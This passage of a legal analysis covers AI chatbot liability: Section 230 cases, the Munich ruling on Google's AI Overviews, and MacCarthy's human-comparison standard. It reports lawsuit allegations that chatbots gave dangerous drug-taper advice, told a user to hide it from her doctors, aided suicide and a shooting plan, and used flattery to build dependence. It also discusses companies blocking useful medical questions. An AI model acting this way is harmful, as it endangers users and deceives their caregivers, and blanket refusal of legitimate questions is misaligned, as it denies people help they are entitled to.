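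*Bouck v. Meta*, decided in the same district in March 2026, involved text and images that Meta's AI allegedly generated. The plaintiffs lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock. In one ad, the television investor Kevin O'Leary appeared to promote a stock-tip group, according to 43(B)log's *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026). The scammers had allegedly used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that turns an advertiser's message into many ads with added text, images and video.

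Judge Richard Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta if these allegations were true. He wrote that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' input, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed a companion case over similar scam ads, *Suddeth v. Meta*. The plaintiffs there alleged that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads, but not that its AI had helped write them.

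Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover new material a model generates but may cover text it copies verbatim. This reading is close to MacCarthy's view, with an exception for quotation. *Bouck* also helps his argument in cases where a user asks a chatbot to write an accusation, because Meta could still be a co-author even though the scammers had chosen the deceptive message.

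But *Forrest* and *Bouck* are weak precedents. Both are trial-court rulings at an early stage, when judges assume that a plaintiff's allegations are true, and Crowell & Moring notes that neither set a fixed rule. The *Bouck* plaintiffs got past Section 230 by alleging that Meta had helped write false statements that led people to buy a stock, but they lost in June 2026 because of that same allegation. Seeborg reasoned that it made the suit about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred them from bringing such a suit under state law. In July another judge applied the same reasoning to two similar suits against Meta.

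By early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own answer. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the *Walters* defamation case in 2025, but relied on what the law firm Quinn Emanuel calls "ordinary fault and damages principles". Claims Journal (2026) reported that a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue defamation claims over Google's Bard chatbot in July 2026. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still described the treatment of AI summaries and chatbots under Section 230 as an "issue of first impression", meaning courts had yet to resolve it.

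Meta has invoked Section 230 to defend its advertising tools. In November 2025 OpenAI argued that Section 230 barred a wrongful-death suit by the family of Adam Raine, according to an NBC News story that 1001rss republished as *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Earlier, in *Walters*, OpenAI had emphasized that the user knew ChatGPT's statements were false and that its terms warned of errors, according to Ballard Spahr (2024). The Raine filing shows that OpenAI has not conceded the Section 230 question, though the company may not expect to win on it, since defendants often plead every defense they can.

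### The Munich ruling

On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I went further than any American court has by ordering Google to stop repeating false claims about two publishers in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that Google's summary had accused a publisher of running subscription scams and operating under shifting names. The system had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. The publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter but got no adequate response, according to *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026).

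According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the decision rested on three grounds: AI Overviews use their own words, the claims did not appear in any of the sources, and treating the summaries like search results would leave victims without a remedy. The third ground closely resembles Volokh's objection. The first could apply even to an accurate summary of someone else's lie, where MacCarthy's wording and the material contribution test lead to different results.

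The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the summaries themselves. The injunction is only interim, and So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) reported that Google planned to appeal. American courts do not have to follow the decision, and the German judges were not interpreting Section 230. The ruling is useful to MacCarthy as an example of a court treating an AI summary as the company's own speech.

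### Is it "generally acknowledged"?

Many experts agree with MacCarthy. GZERO Media reports that many legal experts regard chatbot output as the company's own speech, but that US courts have not tested the point. *Can AI Libel You?*, by Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer, discusses why Section 230 offers AI-generated content no protection. Perault, Cox and Wyden reached similar conclusions in 2023, and Miers has since agreed with them.

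Others call the question open. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* says "ambiguity" defines the law's current status, because the prompt, training data and model design all shape an answer. Reason called the issue "hotly debated" in January 2026. A month before MacCarthy's article, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) wrote that Section 230 was becoming a "battleground" over harm from AI outputs. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep extending the protection as far as possible.

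Law firms that advise technology companies have a reason to preserve a possible defense, and much of the uncertainty concerns summaries and the user's role. MacCarthy's description of expert opinion is fair for cases where a chatbot invents an accusation in reply to an innocent question. But "generally acknowledged" overstates the agreement about generative AI services as a whole, and could lead a reader to think that courts had settled the matter.

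### Bills to exclude AI

Congress could remove the doubt about whether Section 230 covers generative AI. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 1993*, 2023). Under the bill, Section 230 would not block a claim if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service.

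The bill's word "use" covered much more than chatbots. A platform that used a generative model to moderate ordinary posts could have lost its (c)(1) immunity in a dispute over that moderation. The bill would have preserved only the clause on good-faith removals, which platforms rarely use. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court held that X kept its Section 230 protection when it used AI to moderate posts.

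Hawley tried to pass the bill in December 2023 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Fortune. Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) lists the American Civil Liberties Union and the EFF among the groups that opposed it. The bill died in committee.

Opponents and supporters disagreed about what the bill would change. The R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* treated it as a repeal of protection that AI companies already had. MacCarthy reads Section 230 as giving them no such protection for their models' answers. Carson shares that reading but still wants legislation, because he fears that courts will stretch the immunity as they did in *Zeran*. In March 2026 he urged the Senate to pass a newer bill, from Hawley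 and Senator Dick Durbin, that would exclude generative AI from the immunity.

Schonander and MacCarthy asked Congress to affirm that AI companies are responsible for their products but did not propose amending Section 230. This is consistent with MacCarthy's objection in 2021 that every carve-out creates a new boundary to fight over. The phrase "use or provision" would create a large one. But a general statement of responsibility would not stop an AI company from claiming immunity under Section 230, and a judge would still have to decide whether the company was a provider of the answer.

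## 2025 to 2026: how he would hold AI companies liable for harmful answers

If Section 230 does not block a suit over a chatbot's answer, the court needs a standard for judging that answer. MacCarthy proposed one in an August 20, 2025 article that does not mention Section 230. Reuters had just revealed an internal Meta policy document that allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta then apparently withdrew that language. Another Reuters story described a man who died on his way to meet a chatbot that had posed as a real romantic partner.

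### The human-comparison standard

MacCarthy would make a company liable when its chatbot gives "advice, guidance, or recommendations that would create liability if provided by a human". He doesn't want the law to treat chatbots as people. He argues that because they have no consciousness or independent agency, the company that offers them to the public must be responsible for them. The company would have the same free speech defenses as a human speaker.

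He suggests treating a chatbot as if it were the company's agent. An employer is generally liable for a false promise a salesperson makes on the job, even if it trained the salesperson well. The same rule would be demanding for AI companies, because a court would judge the chatbot's answer and the company's care in building the model might not protect it.

A Rhode Island bill, S0358, used a similar test for injuries to people other than the AI's user. It would have made developers liable if the AI's conduct would count as negligent or intentional in a human. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) objected that this could punish developers who had taken considerable care. Many legal claims also depend on what the defendant knew or intended, a problem MacCarthy leaves open. The bill would have presumed that the AI had the required mental state unless the developer proved otherwise.

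MacCarthy's precedent for the agent idea is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but the tribunal made the airline pay (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*).

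The Air Canada decision supports MacCarthy's result more than it supports the theory he uses to reach it. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, which is ordinary negligence by the company. The tribunal's rulings don't bind other courts, and an airline whose chatbot explains its own fares is in a different position from a company whose chatbot will discuss anything.

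### Licensed work

Doctors, therapists and lawyers could use chatbots under MacCarthy's rules, but they would remain liable for any errors, just as if they had worked without AI. When a member of the public asks the chatbot directly, MacCarthy would treat the company as practicing without a license. The company would also be liable for malpractice if the same service from a human professional would be malpractice.

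Courts could apply the malpractice rule without much difficulty, since they already hear doctors testify about whether another doctor's advice was competent. The licensing rule is too broad. As MacCarthy words it, a company practices medicine without a license whenever its chatbot responds to a medical question, even if the answer is correct. But he also says that companies must either make sure such answers are not harmful or stop their chatbots from giving them, which implies that safe answers are allowed. People don't need a medical license to write an article about a drug's side effects, so the rule could be limited to advice about a particular person's condition, which would remove most of the conflict.

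### Disclaimers

MacCarthy argues that warning users not to rely on a chatbot would not excuse an AI company. He asks readers to imagine a carmaker announcing that its brakes sometimes fail, that it doesn't know why, and that drivers should not rely on them. The carmaker would still be responsible, because a product must be reasonably safe for its foreseeable uses. A chatbot that converses in ordinary language will foreseeably get medical and legal questions, and some users will act on the answers.

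Warnings matter more in defamation than in cases about defective products such as bad brakes, because a warning can change how a reader understands a sentence. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely connected him with embezzlement. OpenAI won in 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the company pointed to its warnings and also argued that nobody could reasonably have understood the output as a statement of fact. The result is compatible with MacCarthy's standard, because a person who says "I may have this wrong" can get some of the same benefit, and MacCarthy claims only that disclaimers are not a complete defense.

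He adds that companies seem to be abandoning medical disclaimers anyway, citing *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou. The researchers put 500 medical questions, based on common web searches, to language models from five companies, three times each. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3 percent of answers from the 2022 model and 0.97 percent from the 2025 models.

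The drop is real, but the figure is narrower than it sounds:

- Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. An answer that told the user to consult a doctor did not count.
- The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2025 figure is an average of four models, two of which gave no disclaimers at all.
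- They reached the models through developers' interfaces, with standardized questions, so the results may not match what people see in longer conversations.
- GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in only 0.3 percent of its answers about drug safety, so on that subject there was almost nothing to abandon.

### A question about epilepsy medicine

A lawsuit from October 2026 shows how the standard would work. The parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT in effect practiced medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for tapering her anti-seizure drug, lamotrigine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They say she cut her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero. She died in February 2026. The lawsuit also alleges that the chatbot advised her to hide the changes from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's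 *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*.

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how to come off 400 milligrams of lamotrigine. The chatbot might reply that stopping can bring seizures back and that she should talk to her neurologist, and a human who said the same would not be liable. But if it gives her a week-by-week schedule for her own dose, it is doing something a human would need a license to do.

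In a malpractice case, a court would ask whether a competent neurologist would have given that advice. Doctors take patients off lamotrigine gradually, so the schedule itself might be sound. But it would be hard to defend a doctor who drew one up without knowing the patient's history or arranging to monitor her, and harder still if he told her to keep it secret from her other doctors.

The family would still have to prove that the advice caused the death, and people with epilepsy sometimes die of seizures even when they are on their medicine. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that the taper contributed to Wan's death.

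### The self-driving car article

MacCarthy had worked out the comparison with humans twelve days before the chatbot article, in *Setting the standard of liability for self-driving cars* (2025), a commentary for Brookings. He was writing about cars that need no human driver, such as Waymo's taxis, and he compared four rules:

- **Ordinary product liability:** the victim must prove that a flaw in the car's design or manufacture caused the accident.
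- **Strict liability:** the manufacturer pays for any damage the car causes, whether or not it was defective.
- **Reasonable human driver:** the manufacturer pays if a competent, attentive and unimpaired person would have avoided the accident.
- **Reasonable computer driver:** the manufacturer pays if the car performed worse than a yardstick for self-driving systems, such as the industry average or the state of the art.

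He chose the reasonable-human-driver test and kept ordinary product liability alongside it. His main objection to product liability alone is that victims lack information. Manufacturers keep the details of training, testing and upgrades confidential. Discovery helps only plaintiffs who know what to ask for, and most of the engineers who could interpret the answers work for the industry. Many courts also require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the accident, so an outside expert has to find an affordable improvement that the company missed. Sometimes no such improvement exists, and the victim gets nothing. The driver test relies instead on what jurors already know about how a careful driver behaves.

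MacCarthy rejected strict liability because a manufacturer would have to pay even when a careful human would have crashed too. The computer-driver test, which compares a car with other self-driving cars, would bring back the technical disputes he wanted to avoid. It could also excuse a car for driving into wet cement if every other self-driving car did the same. He kept product liability for collisions that no human could have avoided but rival self-driving cars would have. He did not expect lawsuits to make cars safer than human drivers and left that to regulators.

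His argument about information applies well to chatbots, because a family may have a record of the whole conversation, and a doctor can explain to a jury what was wrong with it without seeing any training data.

The comparison itself is harder to apply to advice, because all drivers do roughly the same job, while advice can come from a doctor, a friend or an author, whom the law treats differently. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, "often couched with spiritual guidance", and that this led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. A doctor could be liable for such advice, but American courts have generally refused to recognize malpractice by clergy. Under MacCarthy's licensing rule, ChatGPT would presumably be compared to the doctor. The rule doesn't show which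 comparison to use for subjects such as parenting, where no license exists.

Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, makes a more cautious proposal in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He would keep developer negligence as the basis of liability, but if a model behaved much like a human committing a crime or an intentional wrong, the case could reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. This would ease the information problem that worries MacCarthy, and developers could still argue that they had been careful.

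### Dependence and the Raine case

Six days after MacCarthy's chatbot article appeared, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they bring claims for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, as well as for unfair competition and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT advised Adam on methods and offered to help write a suicide note. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had not caused his death, that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

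MacCarthy's standard suits the allegations about particular messages. California makes it a crime to deliberately encourage or assist a suicide, and a person who had sent such messages might well face a civil suit too. The standard would not settle what caused Adam's death, but it would avoid an argument over whether ChatGPT is a product. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, as Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, so strict product liability may not apply.

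Other allegations have no clear human counterpart. Plaintiffs in similar cases say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence through persistent memory of intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, flattery and round-the-clock availability. They make this claim in a memorandum accompanying the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which coordinated the lawsuits. A friend who remembers everything, always agrees and is always available has usually done nothing unlawful. The harm may build up over months of messages, none of which would make a human liable. A therapist who cultivated a patient's dependence could be liable, but many of these users never asked for therapy.

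Product liability fits these claims better because a court can examine the design as a whole. MacCarthy urged private plaintiffs and state officials to use product liability and consumer protection law. But he presented the human comparison as a principle that would show what those approaches have in common, and it doesn't do that for these claims. The two separate tests in his car article work better because each covers cases the other misses.

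In February 2026 a judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases, over the Raines' opposition, and paused all 12 until a trial judge was assigned. The families' litigation was still under way in San Francisco on December 1, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general had also sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of making unfounded safety claims and of using flattery and imitated emotion to build dependence.

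### The Florida State University shooting

The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second suit in August, as Cross (2026) reported in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*.

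OpenAI's defense is about what the company knew, and perhaps no employee ever read the conversation. Under MacCarthy's standard, a court would instead ask what a person in ChatGPT's place would have understood from the gunman's messages. That person may be responsible for the shooting if they realized what the questions were for and kept helping, but not if they only answered a few innocent-looking questions about a campus. The duty to warn would again depend on which kind of person the court uses for comparison, because some states require therapists to act on a patient's threats but impose no similar duty on friends.

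### Free speech

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, along with Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. He had formed an intense emotional bond with a chatbot. She claimed negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, and the company invoked the First Amendment. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge wrote that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided whether they are.

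The EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, filed a brief urging higher courts to take up the speech issues, including users' right to receive information from chatbots. MacCarthy would protect speech more than the Florida judge did, since he would let a company raise any free speech defense available to a human. But this only partly answers the two groups, because users have their own interest in receiving information, whoever produces it, and they lose out if a company blocks lawful answers to avoid lawsuits.

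How much protection MacCarthy's rule gives also depends on which human a court compares the chatbot to. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who became severely ill after relying on its mushroom encyclopedia. A doctor who told a patient to eat the same mushrooms would probably lose a lawsuit. A chatbot draws on general knowledge, as the book did, but it answers one person's question, as a doctor does.

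### Refusing useful questions

MacCarthy accepts that some companies will respond by blocking medical, legal and mental health questions. Schneier and Sanders, who also want the law to treat chatbots as company agents, accept this too. They think companies might be unable to run AI lawyers and doctors profitably and write, "We're OK with this outcome."

A company could be sued for a bad answer but would risk little by refusing to answer, because strangers rarely have a legal duty to give advice. Much of the harm from refusals would fall on people who can't easily see a doctor. Platforms face the same imbalance under notice and takedown, where deleting a post is the safe choice. MacCarthy's standard limits the problem somewhat, since a company would not be liable for a mistake that a competent professional could reasonably have made. Protecting general information from liability would help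 more. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of an activity's benefits to others. He also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks, and he wants models to be regulated before release as well.

### Congress and the White House

Schonander and MacCarthy did not ask Congress to adopt the human-comparison standard in June 2026. Besides affirming that existing consumer protection law applies to AI, they wanted it to act on two proposals:

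- A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require developers of the most advanced models to address catastrophic risks before release. A Commerce Department center would write voluntary standards, with $100 million a year for testing.
- The Algorithmic Accountability Act, from Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke, would require companies that deploy AI to assess its effects on consumers and try to reduce the harm. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce it.

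They kept the program narrow to attract both parties, leaving issues such as jobs for later. Neither bill, as they describe it, would specify when a chatbot's answer makes its provider liable. Affirming current law would not settle that question either, because the families suing OpenAI are arguing about what current law requires.

The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published on March 20, 2026, recommended a single national standard that would override state regulation of AI development. It also said states should not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", though states could still enforce consumer and child protection laws. These recommendations have no legal force unless Congress enacts them. If it did, the Institute for Security and Technology expects that states would favor narrow safety rules, since developers could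 challenge broader ones for making them liable for what users do.

Most of the cases above would probably survive such a law. Walters sued over ChatGPT's own false statement, and Bowen Wan was not using the chatbot to commit a crime. The law would be much more likely to block the Florida State University suits, because they concern a user who committed murder. A person who knowingly helped plan the shooting could be liable to the victims, but the White House proposal might shield an AI company from state-law liability for the same help.
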